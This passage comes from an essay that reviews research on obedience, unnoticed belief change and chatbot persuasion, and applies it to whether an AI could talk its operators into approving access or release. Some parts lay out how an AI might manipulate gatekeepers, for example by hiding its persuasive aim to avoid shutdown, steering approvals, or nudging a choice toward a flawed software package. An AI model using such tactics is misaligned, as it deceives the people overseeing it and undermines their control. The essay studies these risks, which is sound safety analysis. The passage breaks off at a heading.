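The comparison is less controlled than in the phone experiments. Most of the forecasters were students, they worked elsewhere, and the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. People answering a questionnaire about patient safety may also give answers that make them look good. Still, these differences alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 2 in 33 and 21 in 22.

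Stanley Milgram had already found a similar gap in the early 1960s, in the best-known experiments on obedience. An experimenter told each participant to shock another person for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, and urged him to go on if he hesitated. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many people in a hundred would continue to the last switch, at 450 volts. Their estimates ranged from none to three and averaged 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65 percent) continued to the end.

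People still underestimate obedience, even though Milgram's experiment is famous. Simply Psychology reports that Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults in 2025 to predict behaviour in the experiment. The adults expected far less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the original 65 percent obedience rate made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves. So someone can apparently accept that most people give in and still believe that he would not, much as McFadzean did after Russell's defeat.

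A more recent experiment used a request closer to opening a door. Bullée and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people with a prepared script to ask 118 employees for their office keys. Among employees who had received no warning about such approaches, 62.5 percent handed their keys to the stranger, compared with 37 percent of those who had been warned. Half of the visitors claimed some authority for the request, but this made no significant difference.

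### What the forecasters leave out

A forecaster and a person facing the request both know what it involves. The forecaster considers whether handing over a phone is a good idea, decides it isn't, and predicts a refusal. The person facing the request may also think it's a bad idea, but would have to refuse an experimenter who is standing there waiting for the phone.

Refusing such a request is awkward because it implies something about the person who made it. A student who won't hand over her phone suggests that the experimenter is dishonest, or at least has no business asking. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) reviews experiments in which participants asked more than 14,000 strangers for things such as lending a phone or writing in a library book. The participants first predicted how many people would agree, and on average they underestimated compliance by 48 percent.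 Bohns thinks they failed to appreciate how awkward it is to say no.

In these experiments, people made forecasts about requests they were going to make themselves. This complicates Armstrong's suggestion that people see the danger more clearly when they imagine themselves as the AI. Taking the asker's side may help someone think of more things to try, but Bohns's participants still underestimated how well a plain request would work.

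The phone experiments give more direct evidence for the awkwardness. Sommers and Bohns asked the students how free, comfortable and awkward they felt, or would feel, about refusing, and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more freedom. Forecasters' predicted feelings scored 4.1, while the students who had faced the request scored 3.3. In the second experiment, the two groups had similar beliefs about whether refusing would cost them their payment, so a mistaken fear of losing money can't account for the difference between them.

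People also seem to predict their own behaviour better when they are upset. Sommers and Bohns cite work by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, in which students who first watched frightening or infuriating film clips predicted more accurately what they would do in an embarrassing situation. Presumably someone who already feels anxious can allow for the anxiety to come more easily than a calm person can.

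Apparent authority worked differently on Hofling's nurses. When the researchers interviewed the 21 who had complied, about half had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. A nurse reading about the case in a questionnaire would spot the overdose much more easily than one reading a number on a box during a night shift, because an unusual dose in a questionnaire is plainly there for a reason.

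Speed adds to both effects. Because Dr Smith was in a hurry, a nurse who stopped to check would have delayed a doctor. In the phone experiments, most students handed over their phones before asking any questions. Greco reports that people who faced the request said they had acted more mindlessly than forecasters had predicted. Sommers and Bohns connect this with an experiment from the 1970s in which Ellen Langer's team asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go first. They were as willing to agree when the person said he had "to make copies", which is no reason to go first, as when he said he was in a rush. But letting someone go first is a smaller favour than handing over an unlocked phone, so mindlessness is probably only part of the explanation.

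Even the researchers kept expecting people to refuse. Bohns told Greco that when they designed the phone request, they were sure nobody would agree, but "two weeks went by before the first person said no".

### When most people refuse

People sometimes refuse even when the request seems to come from an authority. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated Hofling's telephone call under conditions closer to ordinary hospital practice. The caller gave the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose.

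The difference is too large to be explained by small samples. The exact 95 percent interval for Hofling's result runs from about 77 to nearly 100 percent, and for Rank and Jacobson's from about 1 to 35 percent. The conditions must have mattered, but three of them changed at once, so we can't say which mattered most. A familiar doctor's name should if anything have made the order more credible, which suggests that Rank and Jacobson's nurses refused because they knew what too much Valium does, or because a colleague told them not to. An operator who understands a request and can ask someone about it is more like these nurses than Hofling's.

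Simply Psychology describes an intermediate result from a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams treating a child in an emergency. Exactly half of the teams followed it, although their members had colleagues beside them.

Milgram's 65 percent is also only one result among many. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined data from 21 versions of his experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 percent went to the highest voltage. Obedience depended partly on the experimenter's legitimacy, forcefulness and distance from the participant, and on whether other people urged the participant to stop.

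Gina Perry, who worked through Milgram's archive, has argued that the experimenter often pressed participants harder than his script allowed, and that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. If she is right, some of the people who obeyed had realised the shocks were fake. The legal scholar Ric Simmons, quoted by Sommers and Bohns, objects instead that Milgram's experimenter told reluctant participants they had no other choice, and that no court would call a search voluntary if a police officer had said that.

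Later laboratory experiments have also found obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ended the procedure at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 participants in the condition closest to Milgram's went that far. But people may obey because they approve of the purpose. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, participants who had followed orders to give mild shocks explained why, and reasons to do with helping science came up 31 times out of 70. Someone who believes in the research has a reason of his own to continue, unlike someone who gives shocks to avoid a scene.

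The criticisms weaken the obedience figures more than they weaken the gap between forecast and behaviour. Even the average of 43.6 percent across 21 versions of the experiment is far above the 1.2 percent that Milgram's students predicted, although they were predicting only one version. Rank and Jacobson's result is a bigger problem for a general rule. Forecasters who said that nurses would refuse would have been nearly right about the 18 in that study, so whether people underestimate compliance depends as much on the situation as on the forecaster.

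### Requests in writing

In nearly all of the experiments so far, the person making the request was in the same room, and in Hofling's he was on the telephone. A text-only AI has neither a face nor a voice. Bohns and Mahdi Roghanizad have shown that the absence of both can reverse the result.

In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email from a university account. The students who asked in person expected about 5 of the 10 to agree, and about 7 did. Those who emailed expected between 5 and 6, but on average only 0.2 agreed, or about one stranger in fifty.

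An email is easy to ignore, so this result partly reflects how many people read it. The second experiment reduced that problem by asking only people who had already agreed to fill in a paid questionnaire. Each of 60 requesters predicted how many of 7 such people would also edit a document without pay. The pattern was the same but weaker. In the email version, though, only 44 of the 210 people contacted answered, and the researchers had to resample those 44 to make up the groups of 7.

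The table gives the two experiments beside the earlier ones, with all figures as percentages.

| Request | Channel | Who made the forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over an unlocked phone | Face to face | People imagining the request | 28 | 97 |
| The same, with notice of the right to refuse | Face to face | People imagining the request | 30 | 83 |
| Give shocks up to 450 volts | Face to face | Students predicting others | 1 | 65 |
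| Give a drug overdose on an unknown doctor's order | Telephone | Nurses imagining the request | 6 | 95 |
| Fill in a questionnaire | Face to face | The person asking | 51 | 72 |
| Fill in a questionnaire | Email | The person asking | 55 | 2 |
| Edit a document for nothing | Face to face | The person asking | 63 | 78 |
| Edit a document for nothing | Email | The person asking | 59 | 35 |

Requesters predicted almost the same success in person and by email, so they were too pessimistic about asking in person and too optimistic about email. Roghanizad and Bohns attribute the error mainly to trust. People trusted the requester more when asked in person than when asked by email, and requesters had not expected any difference. A requester knows he is an honest student with a form to complete, but forgets that the person reading his email sees only an unexpected message from a stranger.

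The disadvantage remains when people ask friends. In a later study by the same two researchers, people used different channels to ask friends to proofread half a page. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) reports 490 people asking and 1,490 responding across the experiments. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary, people expected the channel to make little or no difference, but it made a large one. Asking in person worked best, and email did worse than audio or video channels.

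This is the best evidence against applying the phone experiments directly to a text-only AI. Much of the pressure on those students came from a person standing in front of them, and an operator can refuse a typed request without facing anyone. Milgram's participants also obeyed less when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. If the claim about judgment rested only on the awkwardness of refusing, it would be weak for text, and the opposite might be true for a message from an unknown sender.

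The email experiments don't settle the matter for the proposer, however, because the forecasts came only from the people asking. Nobody asked the recipients beforehand whether they would agree, so nobody knows whether people overestimate how firmly they would refuse a written request. The AI-box games are the only evidence here on that question, but they differ from email because the gatekeeper had to stay and keep answering. An operator at work falls somewhere between the two. He can close the window, but he opened it because he wanted something from the system, and he may have relied on its answers for months. If emails from strangers fail because recipients don't trust the sender, that history could make him more likely to agree, though the friends who got emails presumably trusted the sender too.

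Half of Hofling's nurses overlooked the dose, and the rest assumed that the doctor knew best. These mistakes seem the most likely to carry over to text, because neither depends on a face or a voice. A supervisor who approves an AI's request for database access could miss a problem by skimming a long explanation, or could assume that a system which has been right all week has a good reason for asking. He would feel no awkwardness in either case, because it would not have occurred to him to refuse.

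## Why people seldom notice that they have been persuaded

The students who handed over their phones at least knew afterwards that they had done it, but someone who changes an opinion during a conversation may not know that it has changed. Experience ought to correct people who underestimate a danger, as when a warehouse owner learns that his lock was weak by finding it broken. An operator whose mind an AI has changed finds no such evidence. His new opinion feels like his own, and he can give reasons for it.

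Persuasion is harder to detect than a physical workaround, but the difference is one of degree. A burglar may copy a key, and intruders can stay in a company's network for months before anyone spots them, while a text-only AI leaves a complete transcript. However, an investigator who finds a copied key knows what it is for. One who reads a transcript learns what the AI wrote and what the operator answered, and still has to work out what the operator would have thought without the conversation. The investigator can ask him what he thought beforehand, but people are bad at recalling their earlier opinions.

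### Remembering an earlier opinion

In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. People who feel that they chose freely to write such an essay tend to move towards its position, and these students did. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, when they had first given their opinions. Students in a comparison group remembered accurately, but those whose opinions had moved reported that they had held their new opinions a week before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of such experiments, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) infer that these students changed their minds without noticing.

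A 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman comes closer to persuasion through conversation. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it, and its opponents became considerably less opposed.

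The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and reminded them that they would check. The former supporters remembered having been opponents, and on average they recalled stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

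The fourth student sat in the room with them, so social pressure may have contributed to their error. Reading alone can produce the same kind of error. For *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams selected students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Six to eleven weeks later, the students read about 1,900 words arguing one side. They then gave their current opinion and tried to recall their first answer.

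The researchers put the answers on a nine-point scale, where 1 was the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 was the opposite extreme. In the first of two experiments, students who read a text arguing against their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but they recalled starting at 3.58.

Part of this is an artefact, because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, whatever they read in between, and memory fades over two months. Both problems also affected the students who read a text that agreed with them. Subtracting that group's changes leaves a shift of about 1.4 points in the other students' opinions in each experiment, and about 0.9 in their recollections of the starting point, so they missed roughly two thirds of their own change. Students who remembered the text better, or could list more of its evidence, were no more accurate about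 their own change. Wolfe and Williams later reversed the order of the two questions and got the same result, so the students weren't just repeating the number they had written a moment earlier.

The psychologist Michael Ross has suggested that such errors arise because people work out what they used to think from what they think now, adjusting only if they have some reason to believe they have changed. This usually works well because most opinions are fairly stable. It fails when people have changed their minds without noticing, which is when an investigator would most want an accurate account of their earlier views.

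Probably few of these students had thought much about research on spanking, and some may have made up their first answer on the spot. A gatekeeper's instruction to refuse is much harder to forget than such an answer, so he is unlikely to recall having always favoured release. He could more easily misremember the opinions that led to his decision, because he may have had no firm view of how reliable the system is, or how much harm a little more access could do, before discussing it with the AI.

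### Giving reasons for a decision

Even people who know they have changed their minds may be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause and report that.

A clear example is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to find several ways to tie them together. The hardest solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants got stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier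 also gave some participants a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. Every one of them said that the useless hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

In a later experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of electric shocks of rising strength. Some first took a dummy pill after the researchers told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people accepted four times as much current as people who could blame such symptoms only on the shocks. The researchers supposed that the first group had attributed their fear to the pill. That explanation may be wrong, but the pill and what the researchers said about it must have affected the result somehow. Yet only 3 of the 12 people interviewed reported making any connection between their fear and the pill. One typical participant thought that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks.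 When the experimenter explained the theory, people usually found it interesting and thought that many others had probably reasoned that way, but said they hadn't done so themselves.

Critics later objected that some of the statistics behind these conclusions were unsound, and that people do have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report a cause correctly when it is conspicuous and plausible. The guard who let in the man in overalls can correctly explain that he did so because he believed something was wrong with the boiler. He will find out that this belief was false when somebody inspects the boiler. A lie can therefore leave evidence, much as a burglar leaves a broken lock. Influence that works through emphasis and omission leaves much less, because every sentence may prove accurate when checked.

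### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The best recent test of whether people notice this sort of influence from an AI is a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks, and each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest.

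About 400 people shopped under each of five conditions. The first group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page without identifying them as sponsored. The second used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The third used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to steer people towards the sponsored books. The fourth used the same persuasive chatbot, but with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of those. The fifth used a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade people without letting them notice. Each person who used a chatbot got one of five models at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

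Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those guesses that were right, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero. Participants also chose whether to swap their book for a dollar, once before and once after the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

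| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2 | 17.9 | about −5 |
| Persuasive chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7 | 9.5 | about −5 |

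People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, so putting those books first made little difference. Persuasion had a large effect, with no significant difference between models.

Only 22.3 percent of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured, so the low detection scores mostly reflect people who noticed nothing. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot, so it must have changed the choices of at least about 34 people in 100. Even if everyone who reported bias was among them, at least about 12 people in 100 were swayed and reported no bias.

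The question about bias may have missed some people who did notice. In the labelled condition, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked which ones, yet the detection score was only 35.1. People may have ignored the labels, or, as Salvi and colleagues suggest, seen them but not connected them with how the chatbot was arguing. But some shoppers may not think of a labelled promotion as bias, in which case a low score would not prove that they were unaware of it.

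The share of people choosing a sponsored book was also only 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a drop of about 12 points. The comparison is slightly less reliable because the two groups took part a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026.

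Hiding the aim reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect by about 60 percent, from 34 points above the neutral chatbot to 14. It also reduced the share of people who reported any bias from 22.3 to 14.6 percent. That would be a poor trade-off for a bookseller, who loses little when a customer notices an advertisement. For an AI whose operators would shut it down if they caught it, even a modest fall in detection could be worth the weaker effect.

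Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots promoted the sponsored books. Nearly all of the chatbots praised these books lavishly, but differences in praise did not predict what people chose. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them, followed by explanations of why a sponsored book suited that particular reader. The researchers did not vary these tactics independently, so the chatbots might have added caveats because a reader was already losing interest in the other books. If the tactics did cause the choices, they would be hard for the reader to spot. Outright false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare, and a person who chose a thriller over a novel that the chatbot had called "slow in places" would remember choosing the more exciting book.

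People who used the chatbots also liked the experience better than people who used the search engine. Nothing in the shopping itself would have given them a reason to be more careful next time. They learned what had happened only because the researchers explained it, which a real shop has no reason to do.

### Books and weightier decisions

Before the explanation, between 30 and 39 percent of people in each condition kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between conditions were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people would otherwise have given up books they had been talked into. Indifference explains the result about as well. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60 percent of people in every condition took a dollar instead of the book they had just picked. Most of them evidently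 didn't care much which book they chose, so they would have been easy to sway.

The explanation changed few decisions. Before it, roughly 35 of every 100 people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book, and afterwards about 5 fewer did. Those who still kept it may have decided that they wanted the book regardless of how they had come to choose it. That is reasonable with a novel, but it would be worrying if an operator took the same attitude to a change in an AI's monitoring after learning why the AI had recommended it.

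Besides having different stakes, a gatekeeper differs from the shopper, who had to choose a book and could choose any of them, because he can refuse by default and knows that one of his options is forbidden. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often a chatbot could get him to break a rule. It is a better model of the many small choices that operators make among permitted options. Suppose a programmer asks an AI which of five software packages to install, and it describes four of them with faint reservations. He has no strong preference, he has to pick one, and he will probably never learn what the others were like. If one of the five has a flaw that the AI could use later, his choice matters even though it seemed trivial to him.

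The researchers add that they observed only a single session. Over months, people might come to trust such a system more, or notice the manipulation and grow suspicious.

### How gullible other people seem

The people in the shock experiment who found the theory plausible for everyone but themselves showed a version of the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983. Researchers usually measure it by showing people a message and asking how much it would influence them and others. In a 2024 reanalysis of two earlier meta-analyses, Moser and Paul estimated that people rate the influence on others higher by an average of 0.83 standard deviations for messages they consider undesirable. That would be about one and a quarter points on a seven-point scale whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5.

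For desirable messages, people instead rated themselves as more influenced than others, by 0.47 standard deviations in one set of studies and by 0.16 in studies of public service announcements. So the influence people deny is the kind that would embarrass them. An operator who finds an AI's argument sound may readily say that it persuaded him, because being open to a good argument reflects well on him. A manager who asks the staff whether the AI has influenced them will hear about these cases and miss the ones that worry him.

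The gap may exist partly because people use different theories of influence for themselves and for others. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people judged effects on others by something like a "magic bullet" model, in which more exposure means more influence, but considered more circumstances when judging effects on themselves.

When people rate others as more influenced than themselves, they might be underestimating the effect on themselves, overestimating the effect on others, or both. Early studies disagreed, partly because they compared people's ratings of influence with attitude changes measured on a different scale. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, used the same questions to measure both. In their first study, 65 students in New Zealand answered six questions about gun control and guessed how their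 classmates would answer. A week later, they read an article against gun control. They then gave their own opinions and estimated their classmates' again, both for the present and for before the article.

On a seven-point scale, the students' opinions had moved by 0.45 points. They thought their own had moved by 0.07 and their classmates' by 0.33. In a second study, on fossil fuels, the researchers compared readers with a separate group who had read nothing. The actual difference was 0.51 points, and readers estimated the effect at 0.18 for themselves and 0.54 for their classmates. In both studies the estimates for classmates were close to the truth, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate error. People underestimated the effect on themselves. The students remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been, the same mistake that Wolfe and Williams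 later found.

The usual rating questions may be unreliable. In their first study, Douglas and Sutton also asked students directly how much the article would influence people, and the ratings showed the familiar gap, 3.83 for classmates and 2.77 for oneself. But the size of a student's gap on that question was unrelated to the gap between the changes the student perceived in classmates and in himself or herself. In the second study, which used a better-matched question, the two gaps were moderately related. *Another Point of View*, a set of essays written forty years after Davison's article, still discusses how to measure the effect and even whether it is real.

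### The case that people overrate gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that the public overestimates how easily people are persuaded. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe and what they know of the speaker, and that most mass persuasion, from propaganda to election advertising, changes few minds. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi surveyed people in Britain and the United States about misinformation. Those who thought others more vulnerable than themselves were the most likely to consider it a danger, especially if the others they had in mind were distant people rather than friends and family. The surveys did not measure how gullible anyone was, but combined with Mercier's evidence they suggest that much of the alarm about manipulation comes from overestimating how gullible strangers are.

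This is a serious problem for the claim about judgment. If people overestimate how easily a message sways the public, they may also overestimate how easily an AI would sway a stranger who guards it. The claim could then be true only if they overestimated physical workarounds even more.

Mercier can be right, and so can Douglas and Sutton, because they deal with different audiences. Most people who come across an election advertisement ignore it, distrust its source or have already chosen a side. The students in New Zealand had to read the article, and the researchers questioned them straight afterwards. An operator is like the students because his job requires him to read what the AI writes. He also has more reason than a voter to trust the source. If people check a speaker's record before believing him, as Mercier argues, an AI with months of correct answers would pass that check, and the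 operator's good sense would lead him to trust it.

In the phone experiments, however, forecasters greatly underestimated how many other people would comply. The wording of the question may explain the difference. People thinking about a message and an audience may fall back on the magic-bullet model and expect influence, while those thinking about a request to one person may imagine that person's decision and expect a sensible refusal. A manager could therefore be alarmed by the question "Could the AI manipulate our staff?" and reassured by "Would anyone here approve that request without checking it?", although both describe the same event. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though it would be easy to do so.

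### Judging colleagues

Duck, Hogg and Terry (1998), in *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility*, found that the third-person effect grew when people compared themselves with someone who was unlike them as an individual. In their first experiment, which used groups the researchers had created, it made no difference whether that person belonged to the same group. This suggests that when an operator compares himself with a colleague, working for the same company matters less than seeming alike. Douglas and Sutton's students judged their classmates accurately, and rated the article's influence on them about the same as its influence on the general public. But it was the start of the semester, and the students hardly knew one another.

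An operator would therefore probably judge a large, unfamiliar workforce much as people judge the public, and might well overestimate how easily it can be persuaded. He would judge a careful engineer he works beside more as he judges himself. Suppose that 20 operators each have a 5 percent chance per year of letting an AI talk them into a bad approval, so the office can expect one a year. An operator who gives himself a 1 percent chance and each of 19 near-strangers 10 percent will expect almost two, which is too high. If he knows and respects the other 19 and gives them 2 percent each, he will expect about 0.4, which is too low, even though his error about himself is the same.

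People who underestimate how easily they themselves are persuaded can do harm even if they overestimate how often it happens overall. Twenty operators may all agree that bad approvals are common and that every request needs a second signature. But if each of them thinks the rule exists because of the other 19, he will see no harm in skipping it when he is busy.

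## How a conversation with an AI changes beliefs and choices

Twenty operators could all underestimate how easily an AI would persuade them even if the AI were bad at persuading. For a long time, people could only guess how persuasive an AI might be, but since 2024 researchers have had tens of thousands of volunteers talk with AI systems instructed to change their minds.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people who believed a conspiracy theory became less convinced of it after discussing it with OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This early result was striking because believers in such theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence. Later experiments have involved political opinions, quiz answers and small sums of money.

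### Measuring a change of opinion

In a typical experiment, a volunteer rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats with an AI for about ten minutes, and rates it again. Other volunteers, chosen at random, chat about something neutral or have no persuasive conversation. Because ratings drift even without persuasion, researchers measure the persuasive effect as the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

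Points on this scale measure how far people moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that a quarter of the volunteers moved 52 points and the rest stayed where they were, so researchers have to count separately how many people changed sides.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid online participants to discuss one of ten British policy proposals in writing, usually for about 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants who had just talked with an AI rated the proposal about 13 points higher than people who had chatted about a non-political subject. Of every 100 who had opposed the proposal before talking with the AI, 48 supported it afterwards. Human persuaders won over between 24 and 34, depending on the group of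 persuaders. Some opponents would have crossed the midpoint of the scale without any persuasion, because someone who starts just below it only has to drift a little. The gap between AI and human persuaders, about 16 opponents in every 100, is therefore more informative than the 48.

Most of the change had worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when the researchers asked the volunteers for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a chatbot's effect had already fallen to between 36 and 42 percent of its original size after one month.

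Opinions about election candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American presidential election. The study had 2,306 participants, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site. According to AEI, an American think tank, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

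Fewer people changed how they said they would vote. Lin and colleagues found that about 3 more in every 100 people said they would vote for Harris after talking with a chatbot that supported her than after talking with one that supported Trump. About 2 more in every 100 chose Trump if the chatbot had supported him rather than Harris. The differences were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment before elections in Canada (8 and 10 in every 100 for the two candidates) and Poland (9 and 6). Perhaps more of the Americans had already made up their minds.

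The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is hard to predict how the same chatbot would affect people in a real campaign, who might not know. But this makes the experiment more like the gatekeeper's situation, and it shows that people can still be persuaded when they know about the attempt.

### Learning a person's reasons and answering them

An AI can ask people why they disagree, which a leaflet writer has to guess. If this matters, a conversation should persuade people more than a fixed message does. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message, and others talked with the same AI for two to ten exchanges. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive with one OpenAI model and 52 percent more with another, a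 gain of about 3 points in each case. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and usually contained far more text than the message, so some of the gain may have come from the extra text.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found no such gain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They tested messages that an AI had customised for the reader and others that drew the reader into an exchange. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Letting people reply evidently isn't enough, and the benefit seems to depend on how the AI uses the conversation.

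Knowing about a person in advance adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the volunteer's first rating and a written explanation of it. In others, they used a system trained on such explanations together with nine facts about each person, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across the methods, and no method added more than 1. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments made no significant difference to people's stated votes.

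At least for political opinions, these results count against the common fear of a machine that manipulates people by using their secret weaknesses. Even without a file on the volunteer, the AI could read and respond to everything the volunteer typed, so the results do not show that listening is useless. They also do not show how much an AI gains by answering objections. To measure that, researchers would need a chatbot that converses normally but ignores whatever the other person says, and none of these experiments included one.

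An operator's reasons may also be more useful to an AI than a voter's. A voter's objection to a tax is much like other people's, and the AI probably has an answer ready. An operator might hesitate over a request because he once approved a similar one and it broke the payroll system. A general argument wouldn't address that, so the AI would gain more by asking him why he hesitates. This is speculation, since the experiments tested only public issues.

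### Supplying facts faster than a person can

The best-supported explanation of AI persuasion is that an AI can produce many specific claims. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions, each based on a theory of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or telling stories. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than that plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences.

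The researchers also found that each additional claim that someone could check was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by telling chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. After an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre, one of the Canadian candidates, about 7 more people in every 100 said they would vote for him than before. With the instruction to avoid facts, the increase was between 2 and 3. The instruction made no significant difference for chatbots that supported his rival, Mark Carney.

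The strongest test came in 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. They had recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best could win £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second.

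The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

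When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead disappeared. The estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of less than 2 points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Volunteers rated the slowed AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, while their ratings of how well understood they felt fell only about half as much. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, it is unclear which mattered more. The slowed AI could still do harm, since it did as well as some of the best debaters in the world who had received extra coaching.

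Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case whatever it contains, or more claims might give the AI a better chance of finding the one that matters to a particular listener. The third explanation is relevant to the proposer of 2002, who looked for a single sentence that would persuade him. An AI can give him dozens of claims in fifteen minutes, and it may be enough for one of them to match a doubt he already has.

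### More claims and less accuracy

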